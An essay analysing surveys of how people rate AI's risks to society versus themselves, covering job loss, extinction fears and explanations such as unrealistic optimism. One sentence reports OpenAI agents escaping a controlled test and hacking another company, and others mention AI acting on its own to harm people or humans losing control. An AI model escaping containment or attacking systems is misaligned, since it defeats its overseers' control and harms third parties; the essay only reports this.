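In the summer of 2024, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked 4,947 adults to rate AI's impact from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), once for society and once for "you personally". The department's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports that 33% expected a negative impact on society and 43% a positive one. For themselves, 29% expected a negative impact and 39% a positive one. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 10 percentage points on both questions.

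This looks more like the Fox News result than the one from Gottfried and colleagues. Both positive and negative expectations were less common for the self than for society, and twice as many people said they didn't know (8% compared with 4%). The department's report correctly says that many people see AI positively at the societal level while fewer are optimistic about its impact on them, but it omits that fewer were pessimistic as well.

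The word "society" may explain why Gottfried and colleagues found a difference in direction and Fox News did not, but perhaps only where people are already gloomy about public life. In the 2024 American survey, about half of adults expected AI to be bad for elections and for the news people get, while 44% expected it to be good for medical care. People could easily count worse elections as harm to society and better medical care as a benefit to themselves. But the British survey also asked about "society", and the balance of opinion there was the same for society as for respondents themselves. Testing the explanation would require asking one sample about society, about other people's daily lives and about their own.

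The clearest reversal comes from the same British survey, in DSIT's telephone interviews with adults with very low digital engagement, whom an online survey would miss. Among the 77 who had heard of AI, 43% expected it to have a positive impact on society and 34% a negative one, close to the figures for everyone else. But only 17% expected a positive impact on themselves, while 51% expected a negative one. A fifth rated the impact on themselves 0 out of 10, the worst possible score.

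With 77 people, any percentage could easily be off by 11 points, so the exact size of this reversal is unreliable. But chance is unlikely to explain the fall in optimism from 43% to 17%, especially since the same people answered both questions. My guess is that someone who avoids the internet can believe AI will help hospitals catch cancer and still expect to be stuck on the phone with a machine when the bank branch closes. The survey doesn't show whether this explains the fall.

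The table below counts only people who took a side, leaving out those who expect mixed effects or no effect and those who don't know. It therefore measures whether the people it counts expect AI to be better or worse for themselves than for others.

| Survey | Others | Negative about others | Negative about self | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 (unmatched questions) | The United States | 67% | 64% | 3 points |
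| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Society | 71% | 57% | 14 points |
| Fox News, April 2026 | People's daily lives | 54% | 54% | None |
| DSIT, 2024, online sample | Society | 43% | 43% | None |
| DSIT, 2024, digitally disengaged | Society | 44% | 75% | 31 points in reverse |

The British government's latest figures don't provide a newer comparison. DSIT (2026) published results from a much larger survey of 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, but the release reports a rating of AI's overall impact only for society, not for respondents personally. A survey of that size could have shown whether the reversal holds in a larger group of people who rarely go online.

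The paired results above also come only from the United States, Britain and Poland. They are a poor guide to India or Brazil, where people may hope for more from AI and have different jobs, public services and safety nets.

### Do some groups exempt themselves more than others?

People with less at stake, like the retired nurse, might have wider gaps, and the February 2026 survey offers some evidence on this. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), and those for men and women come from its *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). The last column is the net balance of answers (positive minus negative) for the self minus the net balance for society.

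| US adults | Society: negative / positive | Self: negative / positive | Improvement in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 48% / 14% | 37% / 20% | 17 points |
| Ages 30–49 | 39% / 17% | 30% / 26% | 18 points |
| Ages 50–64 | 38% / 18% | 28% / 24% | 16 points |
| Ages 65 and over | 35% / 15% | 28% / 17% | 9 points |
| Men | 36% / 22% | 27% / 29% | 16 points |
| Women | 43% / 11% | 33% / 17% | 16 points |

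The gap is narrowest in the oldest group, the opposite of what the nurse's situation would suggest. Much like everyone else, older people were less likely to expect harm to themselves than to society. They differed mainly in being hardly more likely to expect benefits for themselves than for society, whereas among people aged 30 to 49 the share expecting a positive impact was 9 points higher for themselves. Also, 29% of older people were unsure about the impact on themselves. So the nurse may have good reasons for feeling safe, but those reasons don't seem to produce the gap in the population as a whole.

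Women were more pessimistic than men about both society and themselves, but both groups were 16 points less pessimistic about themselves than about society. Because men had a less negative view of society, the same gap left them slightly optimistic about themselves, with 29% positive and 27% negative. Looking only at whether each group was optimistic or pessimistic could wrongly suggest that only men exempt themselves.

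The Polish results are similar. Women's risk estimates were 4.87 points higher than men's across the four questions, a larger difference than the one between respondents' own circles and the average person in the world. Muniak writes that the tendency to shift risk onto others is stronger among women, but the test in the SWPS University report found no evidence that the gap differed by sex, age, education or employment status. The sample included 298 people living on pensions and 533 in work. With an average gap of only a few points, a study of this size could miss modest differences between groups, but the result makes it unlikely that the Polish gap comes mainly from pensioners who have no job to lose.

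## Why do people expect AI to take jobs but not their own?

Employment is the best documented case of people expecting AI to harm others more than themselves. About seven in ten American adults think AI will reduce the number of jobs, while about three in ten workers are concerned about losing their own. Most workers would keep their jobs even if AI eliminated millions of others, so much of this difference needs no psychological explanation. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because musicians in one survey thought they were safer than other people in the same role.

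### Is the gap growing?

In March 2026, 70% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share of employed people who were concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. The gap between the two figures grew from 35 points to 40, while the ratio between them fell from 2.7 to 2.3. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly three or four points, so chance could explain the changes in the gap and the ratio, but it is much less likely to explain the rise in both kinds of pessimism.

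Personal concern has also risen only recently. It was 24% in May 2023, slightly above the 2025 figure (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

Different groups answered the two questions, which also covered different outcomes. Comparing only workers removes the difference in respondents, but the gap remains. Among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer opportunities and 32% were concerned about their own job. Among blue-collar workers, the figures were 73% and 22%. The difference in outcomes is harder to remove because opportunities can become scarcer without any existing job becoming obsolete.

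This matters most for the young. Of adults born between 1997 and 2008, 81% expected fewer opportunities, the highest share of any generation, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. A 20-year-old waiter who plans to change careers may not care whether his job exists in ten years, but he may care a great deal whether anyone will hire him as a junior accountant. A question about "your job" misses that worry.

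### How the wording moves the figure

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The 20-year period makes it easier to expect fewer jobs without fearing for one's own, since a 50-year-old worker will be 70 and probably retired by the end of it.

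The most closely matched questions about jobs come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, also from June, in which the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Ipsos (2026) reports that 75% were concerned that AI will eliminate jobs "in some professions" and 53% that it will put "me or someone in my household" out of work, a gap of 22 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about both, but the gap was similar for Democrats (84% and 61%) and Republicans (72% and 47%).

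Gallup asks workers only about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The share is lower when Gallup asks for a forecast. In early 2026, about 19% of workers thought their job was somewhat or very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation or AI (Makridis, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*). Usually only 3% or 4% call this "very likely".

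| What people expected or worried about | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs in some professions | All adults | 75% | Ipsos |
| Fewer US jobs over 20 years | All adults | 71% | McClain and Park |
| Fewer job opportunities | All adults | 70% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI putting the respondent or someone in the household out of work | All adults | 53% | Ipsos |
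| AI making the respondent's job obsolete | Employed people | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Technology making the respondent's job obsolete | Employed people | 27% | Saad |
| Respondent's job at least somewhat likely to go within five years | Employed people | 19% | Makridis |

### Why a household is at greater risk than a worker

A question about the household covers more jobs than one about the respondent's own job, just as the Polish question about "you or those closest to you" covered more people. If two earners each have an independent 10% chance of losing their job, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. A plumber who feels safe in her own job may still worry about her husband, who writes advertising copy. People without a job can also answer, so the retired nurse would count among the 53% if her son lived with her and she feared for his job.

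Household size probably can't account for the whole difference between 30% and 53%. If every home had two earners, 30% of workers feared for their own job, and partners' fears were independent, at least one partner would be afraid in 51% of homes. Many homes have one earner or none, so the true figure would be lower. The rest of the difference may come from people worrying about each other's jobs, from the phrase "out of work", which sounds more immediate than "obsolete", or from Quinnipiac interviewing by phone while Ipsos used its standing panel.

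In the poll covered by Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 15% of respondents were "not at all concerned" that AI could put someone in their household out of work, and 22% were "not very concerned". The article incorrectly described both groups, 37% in total, as not worrying about this at all.

Survey questions that also ask about people the respondent knows can make rare events look common. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that, according to research, the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller, but the two figures measure different things. If each respondent knows the work history of 100 people, and one worker in 300 has lost a job to AI, about 28% of respondents should know someone who has. The respondents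 may still be wrong about the cause, since employers don't always explain why they let someone go.

### If one job in ten disappears

As with a hazard that ruins one person in ten, AI could eliminate many jobs while most workers keep theirs. If it eliminated one job in ten in a country with 160 million workers, about as many as the United States has, 16 million people would lose their jobs and 144 million would keep them. If every worker polled beforehand had expected job losses but not the loss of their own job, nine in ten would have been right on both counts.

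This holds even if the risk is unequal. If half the workers face an 18% chance of losing their job and the other half a 2% chance, the average is still 10%, and every worker is right to think they will probably keep their job.

The calculation depends on how many jobs people expect to disappear, which none of the questions above covers. "Fewer jobs" could mean 1% fewer or 50% fewer. If someone expects half of all jobs to go, the average worker has a one in two chance of losing their job, and that person needs a good reason to think their own chance is much smaller. Without the number, nobody can tell whether the 71% and the 30% conflict.

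In Gallup's five-year forecast, 19% of workers think their own job is likely to disappear. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, their answers imply the loss of at least 9.5% of all jobs (half of 19%). The other 81% presumably don't put their own risk at zero, which would push the total higher. Some people surely use "somewhat likely" for chances below 50%, so 9.5% isn't a firm minimum. But the answers suggest that workers are hardly complacent about their own jobs, and that their combined forecasts imply losing something like one job in ten within five years.

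### Keeping your job in a worse job market

The one-in-ten calculation counts only people who lose a job, but AI could harm workers in other ways. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees uses AI instead of replacing the 30 who retire each year. After four years it employs 880 people and has dismissed nobody. Every employee who said "my job is safe" was right, but young people would probably have filled many of the 120 jobs that no longer exist.

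AI may also hurt workers whose jobs it doesn't eliminate. A translation agency can pay less per page once software writes the first draft, so a translator can lose a third of her income without losing her job. Someone dismissed for a reason unrelated to AI may need eight months to find work instead of three. A worker who expects all this can still sensibly answer "not concerned" when asked about obsolescence, because the question doesn't cover lower pay or longer job searches.

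Surveys about these harms find a lot of worry. In a March online survey of 6,594 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), 79% were concerned that young people entering the workforce would find fewer openings because of AI. The firm concluded that voters worry about job losses even if they don't see them as an immediate threat. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,533 people who were employed or loosely attached to the workforce. Two-thirds expected AI to make things worse for workers by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, and only 6% expected workers to benefit most.

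These answers are mostly about young people or workers in general, so they don't show how many people expect lower pay or a longer job search for themselves. If researchers asked workers about this, they would probably find a smaller gap between what people expect for themselves and for others than when they ask about obsolescence, because a weak job market affects many people who never lose a job.

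### Musicians and students

*Other People's Problems*, a sociology conference paper presented in August 2026, surveyed music practitioners about losing work to AI and undergraduates about losing academic skills to it. The researchers predicted that both groups would see less risk to themselves than to their colleagues or classmates, a pattern they call "comparative AI optimism". They wrote the conference abstract before they had finished collecting data. *Appendix A*, a document labeled "OPP 2026" with the same two-survey design, gives results for 115 music practitioners and 145 students.

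The music practitioners rated the likelihood that AI would replace various workers from 1 ("not at all likely") to 10 ("completely likely").

| Whose work AI might take | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Workers across the economy | 6.9 |
| Workers in the music industry | 6.1 |
| People in the respondent's own role, such as pianist or sound technician | 4.3 |
| The respondent | 3.6 |

More than half of the total decline comes between the industry and the respondent's role. In the American climate surveys, much of the apparent self-exemption similarly came from people exempting the place where they live. Here people seem to exempt their kind of work. One reason may be that people know the awkward parts of their own job but only the outline of other people's. A pianist, for example, knows that her job includes calming nervous singers and coping with badly tuned pianos.

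The last step, from the role to the respondent, is the most interesting because it compares people who do the same kind of work. The difference is only 0.7 points, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is still imperfect, since AI could replace some pianists without replacing the one answering. Whether the difference reflects unrealistic optimism, the tendency to think bad events are more likely to happen to others, depends on how risky each person's job really is.

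The students rated their agreement, again on a scale up to 10, that loss of academic skills is "a real problem". For problems "right now", they averaged 6.8 for their peers and 4.8 for themselves. Over the long term, the averages rose to 7.6 and 5.5. The gap was about two points both times, so students don't seem to have felt safer than their peers merely because they expected the harm to come later. As with the musicians, though, each student was comparing one person with a group.

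Both samples are small and unlikely to represent musicians or students in general. The researchers aimed for 150 people in each group but had trouble finding enough music practitioners without relying heavily on music schools and conservatories. All the students attended one university.

### Do workers in exposed jobs see the danger?

People are more likely to fear losing their jobs within five years if AI can do more of the tasks in their occupation. Makridis found this by combining Gallup's surveys with a measure of occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a generative AI model can do at least as well as a person. The difference between more and less exposed occupations began to widen in early 2026.

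Workers also seem to revise their views when the technology changes. In August 2023, in its first survey after the release of ChatGPT, Gallup found that the share of college-educated workers who worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete had risen to 20%, from 8% in 2021. Among workers without a degree, the share had barely changed, at 24%. This is roughly what one would expect if people had noticed that the new systems do written work but not manual work.

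So workers appear to have some idea of who is most at risk, but they may still misjudge the size of the risk. If accountants put their chance of losing their job at 10% and roofers put theirs at 2%, they may have the order right while the true chances are 40% and 8%. To check the size, researchers need to record people's forecasts and see what happens. If the forecasts are accurate, about 20% of those who say "20%" will lose their jobs. Gallup's earliest five-year forecasts date from 2023, so nobody can score them fully until 2028. Even then, answers such as "somewhat likely" will be difficult to score.

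Exposure to AI is also an imperfect measure of the risk to workers, because an employer whose AI does half of a job's tasks may either cut staff or take on more work. A Gallup analysis of official statistics from 2017 to 2024 found that earnings followed much the same path in more and less exposed artistic occupations. Employment grew slightly more slowly in some highly exposed occupations in 2023. The musicians' low ratings for themselves would have been about right for that period. But AI systems have improved enormously since 2024, and average earnings leave out anyone who never got hired.

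In New Zealand, Massey University researchers interviewed ten people from the creative industries who worried about AI displacing paid roles but could not name specific examples. The university's main finding was an effect on entry-level roles, which people with established careers can easily miss.

Even people who have lost work can find it hard to tell whether AI was the cause. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters that she had recently lost a job writing advocacy letters to government officials. She suspects that AI played a part, but her former client may be the only one who knows. A study of how accurately people predict losing work to AI would have to decide how to count her.

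### Does using AI at work make people more or less worried?

People who use AI every day see its mistakes, yet Makridis found that frequent users were more likely to expect to lose their jobs. In most Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or less to think it very likely that they would lose their job within five years. The difference was largest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

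This doesn't prove that using AI causes the worry. A translator may use AI constantly because AI is good at translation, and fear for her job for the same reason. People also choose whether to use it. In the survey of workers that NationofChange reported, 51% of those who used AI at work at least a few times a month did so mostly or entirely by choice, and 14% mostly or entirely because their employer required it (Ipsos, 2026).

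Quinnipiac's March figures show no consistent pattern across groups of workers:

| Employed people | Use AI in their job | Concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 49% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 18% | 22% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 62% | 21% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 11% | 30% |
| Men | 36% | 23% |
| Women | 28% | 39% |

White-collar workers use AI more than blue-collar workers and worry more. But the richest households use it far more than the poorest and worry less, perhaps because they have savings or hold senior positions. These are group averages, so they don't contradict what Makridis found about individuals, but they suggest that use is only one of several influences on worry.

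How an employer treats people also seems to matter. Among workers who gave their workplace the highest rating for respect, the link between frequent AI use and fear was 6.8 points weaker than among the rest. It was 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Both differences held when Makridis followed the same workers over time. He concludes that good management changes how people interpret the same risk, though Gallup sells management advice and so has an interest in that conclusion. The risk itself may also differ. A company that treats its staff well may be slower to replace them with software, so some of the calmer workers may be right to be less afraid.

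## If people fear human extinction from AI, do they expect to die from it?

Unlike job losses, human extinction would spare nobody, so anyone who expects AI to wipe out humanity within their lifetime has to expect to die from it. Most Americans now say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival. But people can be concerned about extinction and still think it is unlikely or far off.

### Turning humanity's risk into one person's

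A person's chance of dying in an AI extinction depends on how likely extinction is and on whether they would live long enough to see it. To work it out, take each future year, multiply the chance that extinction happens in that year by the chance that the person would otherwise still be alive, and add up the results:

chance of dying from it = E(1) × S(1) + E(2) × S(2) + E(3) × S(3) + …

E(1) is the chance that extinction happens in the first year from now, and S(1) is the person's chance of otherwise being alive then.

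Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, spread evenly over the next 30 years, or a third of a percentage point per year. At current American death rates, a 40-year-old can expect to be alive for about 28 of those years, so their chance of dying from it is roughly 9%. The retired nurse, who is 71, can expect to live about 16 more years, so her chance is about 5%.

The chance of dying from an AI extinction depends a lot on when it might happen. The table shows this chance if the total risk is 10% and is spread evenly over the period shown.

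| Age now | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | 50 to 80 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 40 | 10% | 9% | Less than 1% |
| 71 | 9% | 5% | Almost zero |

If the danger is close, the societal and personal risks are nearly equal. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A 40-year-old who agreed would have to put their own risk at nearly 10%, about four times their risk of dying from everything else in that decade. The nurse already has roughly a one in five chance of dying from something else by 81, so the same forecast would change her prospects less.

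The calculation assumes that a catastrophe leaves no survivors, but some people who warn about AI don't predict that. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better ways of aligning it with human intentions. In that case "most people could die", he wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If a catastrophe killed 60% of people at random, each person's risk would be 60% of the figure in the table. Humanity could also lose control of its future without anybody dying, and some people who fear for "humanity" may mean that.

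### What Americans said in September 2026

AI safety was unusually prominent in the news that month. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. The Straits Times reported that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about those calls.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

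*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 22% saw a very small risk or none. In addition, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. The headline goes further than the figures, because a person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified.

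Two other polls that month covered broader dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of 2,051 adults worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. But such harm could include an AI agent emptying someone's bank account, which doesn't threaten the species. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks "very serious". Those risks could include scams and unemployment as well as extinction.

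### Concern, likelihood and date

YouGov (2026) used more explicit wording that spring, when it asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned and 18% were not sure. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that had studied an earlier YouGov poll with the same question, pointed out that the answers, like most answers about concern, mix perceived likelihood, perceived severity and anxiety.

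More people seem to be concerned about extinction from AI than think it is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In a 2025 poll reported by Android Central, a much higher share, 53%, said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Some respondents may have taken "destroy" to mean ruining human life rather than ending it. In the same poll, 60% thought AI would probably become advanced enough to help with problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% thought both outcomes were likely. They could expect AI to help cure cancer before it kills everyone, but some of them probably used "likely" to mean "I can imagine it".

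Adding a deadline reduces the numbers further. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 and 50 years. It estimated that 9% of the population thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. In a YouGov poll that month, which set no time limit, 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. The surveys also used different answer options and panels, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop from 44% to 22%.

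| What people judged | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026, reported by The Blaze | 63% at least moderate |
| Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 2025 poll reported by Android Central | 53% at least somewhat likely |
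| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% at least somewhat concerned |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI | Jain, May and June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |

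Only the last two rows have a date, which is necessary for the personal calculation. Even these rows don't give a percentage for each respondent, and no question in the table is about whether people expect to die from AI.

### Do people who fear extinction expect AI to harm them?

The spring 2026 YouGov survey comes closest to answering this because it asked the same people about extinction, society and their own lives. While 45% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, 28% expected its effects on their own lives to be negative. So at least 17% of the sample were concerned about extinction but didn't say that AI would be bad for them. Up to 12 of those 17 points could come from people who were unsure how AI would affect their own lives, since 12% gave that answer.

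The difference is even larger for the size of the effect. When YouGov asked how much AI would affect society, 61% said "a lot", but only 19% said the same about their own life. At least 26% of the sample must therefore have been concerned about the end of the human race without saying that AI would affect their own life a lot. Extinction would affect their lives a lot, so they can't have been expecting it when they answered the question about their own lives.

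That doesn't make them inconsistent. A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 95% chance that it will mostly help her with paperwork can be very concerned about extinction and still describe the probable effect on her life as small and positive. Because the two questions about her own life are about what AI's effects "will be", she would reasonably answer with the most likely outcome. She might answer very differently if asked about the worst plausible outcome.

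The survey also found an ordinary gap between what respondents expected for society and what they expected for themselves. Of the respondents, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The share expecting positive effects was 31% in both cases.

### How someone can fear extinction without expecting to die

The simplest explanation is that people think extinction is possible but improbable. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks they will probably survive. But 10% is a large personal risk. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate it from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, whereas AI researchers may use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A low probability can't explain the 17% in the Politico poll who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Unless they were exaggerating, they must either expect to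 die from it or think it will happen after they are dead.

Even someone who is certain that AI will cause human extinction could feel safe if they expected it to happen far in the future. The 2023 figures support this explanation, since more than twice as many people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. But age complicates this explanation. Rethink Priorities found that older people were less likely to consider extinction within 50 years a possibility, even though the chance of it doesn't depend on who is answering. They may have been thinking about their own remaining years. But they were also more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, so many of them may have doubted that it could do so much damage.

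Some people may agree that extinction is likely without having thought much about it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, told a reporter that he was unsure about killer robots, but a poll respondent with equally vague views might pick "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities raised this problem about its own poll, and wrote that more work was needed to distinguish meaningful attitudes from "pseudo-opinions".

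Voters' priorities fit this explanation but don't prove it. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their two most important issues. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with 6% of all voters. Believing that AI will probably end humanity therefore seems to make almost no difference to how high people rank it as an issue. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters might also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that politicians can prevent it.

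People could also imagine the catastrophe happening to others. The words "human race" may make them picture crowds in a burning city, seen from a safe distance. Only this explanation involves a clear mistake, because literal extinction would kill them too. It is plausible, given how readily people assume that other dangers won't affect them, but none of the questions above can detect it.

To test whether people who fear extinction from AI expect to die from it, a pollster would need three numbers from each person: the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years, the chance that they would otherwise be alive when it happened, and the chance that it will kill them. If a woman answered 20%, 90% and 5%, her first two answers would imply a personal risk of 18%. Thinking extinction unlikely or distant wouldn't explain the 13-point gap, because her first two answers already account for both. She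 might be exempting herself, or she might have trouble multiplying percentages. Asking her to explain her answers would help distinguish the two.

### What has changed since 2023

Rethink Priorities ran its poll a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Worry was also more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. People may find it easier to imagine losing a job than human extinction, and they have more reason to plan for job loss.

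Respondents may have played down how likely they thought extinction was for fear of seeming unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden their views, or people may be bad at guessing what others think.

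More recent figures on the causes of extinction aren't directly comparable. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three likely causes, and 16% chose robots or AI. Nuclear war was still far ahead, at 55%. Adults under 30 were more likely to choose AI (21%) than those aged 65 and over (11%).

YouGov's question about the end of the human race offers a better comparison because its wording stayed the same. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. Three years later the figure was 45%, even though AI had become much more capable.

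Liberals and conservatives have since moved apart. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Since overall concern was still flat in the spring, much of the rise among liberals may have come over the summer, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% can't show how much concern has grown, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is much easier to be concerned about than YouGov's "will cause the end".

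## Is the gap a bias or a reasonable judgement?

People who expect AI to harm others more than themselves may have good reason to think they are safer, or they may just assume that bad things happen to other people. When a danger falls heavily on a minority, most people are safer than average, so most people can say they are without being biased. But everyone's individual risks must average out to the population's average risk, and a few surveys suggest that people's estimates of their own risk are, on average, lower than their estimates of the average person's.

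Psychologists proposed several causes for gaps of this kind, all before ChatGPT existed. The table lists them alongside uneven exposure, the only explanation that doesn't require anyone to be wrong.

| Explanation | Who should show the gap | What should shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven exposure | People whose own risk really is low | A danger that threatens everyone about equally |
| Unrealistic optimism | Nearly everyone, including people at high risk | Comparing oneself with a close friend, or having suffered the harm before |
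| Impersonal impact hypothesis | People who know the danger mainly from the media | Learning about it from experience |
| Psychological distance | People who think the harm will come late, or somewhere else | Effects that are close in time and place |
| Third-person effect | People who think they are harder to fool than others | Discovering that they have been fooled |

### How most people can be safer than average

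Suppose 80 out of 100 workers have a 5% chance of losing their job to AI, and the other 20 have a 30% chance. The average risk is 10% (80 × 5% plus 20 × 30%, divided by 100), so the 80 are right to call their own risk below average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same point in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* with the number of legs people have. Nearly everyone has more legs than average, because a few people have fewer than two and this pulls the average below two.

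Workers also know things about their own risk that forecasters don't. A bookkeeper knows whether her firm has stopped hiring, whether her clients would accept a chatbot, and how many months she could live on her savings. She knows much less about the average worker, so it would be odd if her estimates of her own risk and the average worker's always matched.

A small Finnish study shows how hard it can be to tell this kind of knowledge from complacency. For *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues surveyed 35 visitors to a public science event about software that makes pictures from written descriptions. Most saw no danger to themselves, but many saw dangers to society, such as fake news and artists losing work. The researchers concluded that many people are oblivious to the personal risks. Only 12 of the 35 had ever tried an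 image generator, though later researchers sometimes treat the result as a finding about users.

The ten participants who considered themselves artists were worried about their own work. Another participant, who was not an artist, said an artist would have reason to fear going out of business. We would expect this difference if some people are more exposed to the risk than others, and the view seems sensible for someone who doesn't sell pictures. But the non-artists may have overlooked a risk to themselves, since anyone with photographs online can end up in a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI).

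The survey also asked people to name dangers in their own words, so people who left out a danger may have considered and dismissed it, or may not have thought of it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, instead gave 960 Americans concrete situations, such as asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe when a friend has an allergy. Their participants named a wide range of risks. The Finns may therefore have seemed more oblivious than they were because they couldn't think of examples on the spot.

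### Why the average still has to come out right

If all 100 workers in the example know their own risk, 80 say 5% and 20 say 30%, so their answers average 10%, which is the true average risk. The two averages match however unevenly the risk is spread, because each worker's risk counts once in the average. They also match when workers can't know their exact risk, as long as the workers are calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that about one in ten of those who say "10%" later loses their job.

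Now suppose that the 20 exposed workers say 15% instead of 30%. The average forecast falls to 7%, and three more people lose their jobs than the group's forecasts implied. A pollster who asked only whether people's risk was above or below average would miss this error, because the 80 would still be right to say "below" and the 20 would still be right to say "above". The pollster would have to ask for numerical estimates to find that the workers most at risk were underestimating their risk.

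When people on average rate their own risk below the average person's, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which until the outcome is known. If workers put their own risk of losing their job at 7% on average and the average worker's at 10%, and 7% then lose their jobs, they were right about their own risk and overestimated the average worker's.

To apply this test to AI, a survey needs a representative sample and must ask how likely the same harm is, over the same period, for the respondent and for the average person. SWPS University's Polish survey comes closest. Its respondents were a cross-section of the country, so their average risk should be about the same as the average citizen's. They put the risk to themselves and those close to them 2.4 points lower, although including friends and family should have made it higher. So Poles as a group have probably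 made a small mistake.

About half of that mistake concerns respondents' cities rather than respondents themselves. They also rated the average person in their own city 1.2 points below the average citizen, even though those cities together hold much of the country's population. It is unclear how people in villages interpreted the question, but this looks like the pattern in the American climate surveys, where people exempt their own community.

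SWPS University attributes the gap to unrealistic optimism, partly because it found no evidence that the gap varied with age, education or employment. It reasons that the gap should vary with people's circumstances if they were judging those circumstances. This is a fair argument, since a pensioner can't lose a job. But the question covered private life as well as work, and a pensioner whose son drives a taxi has reason to worry about the son's job. The argument would be stronger if the survey had asked people only about themselves.

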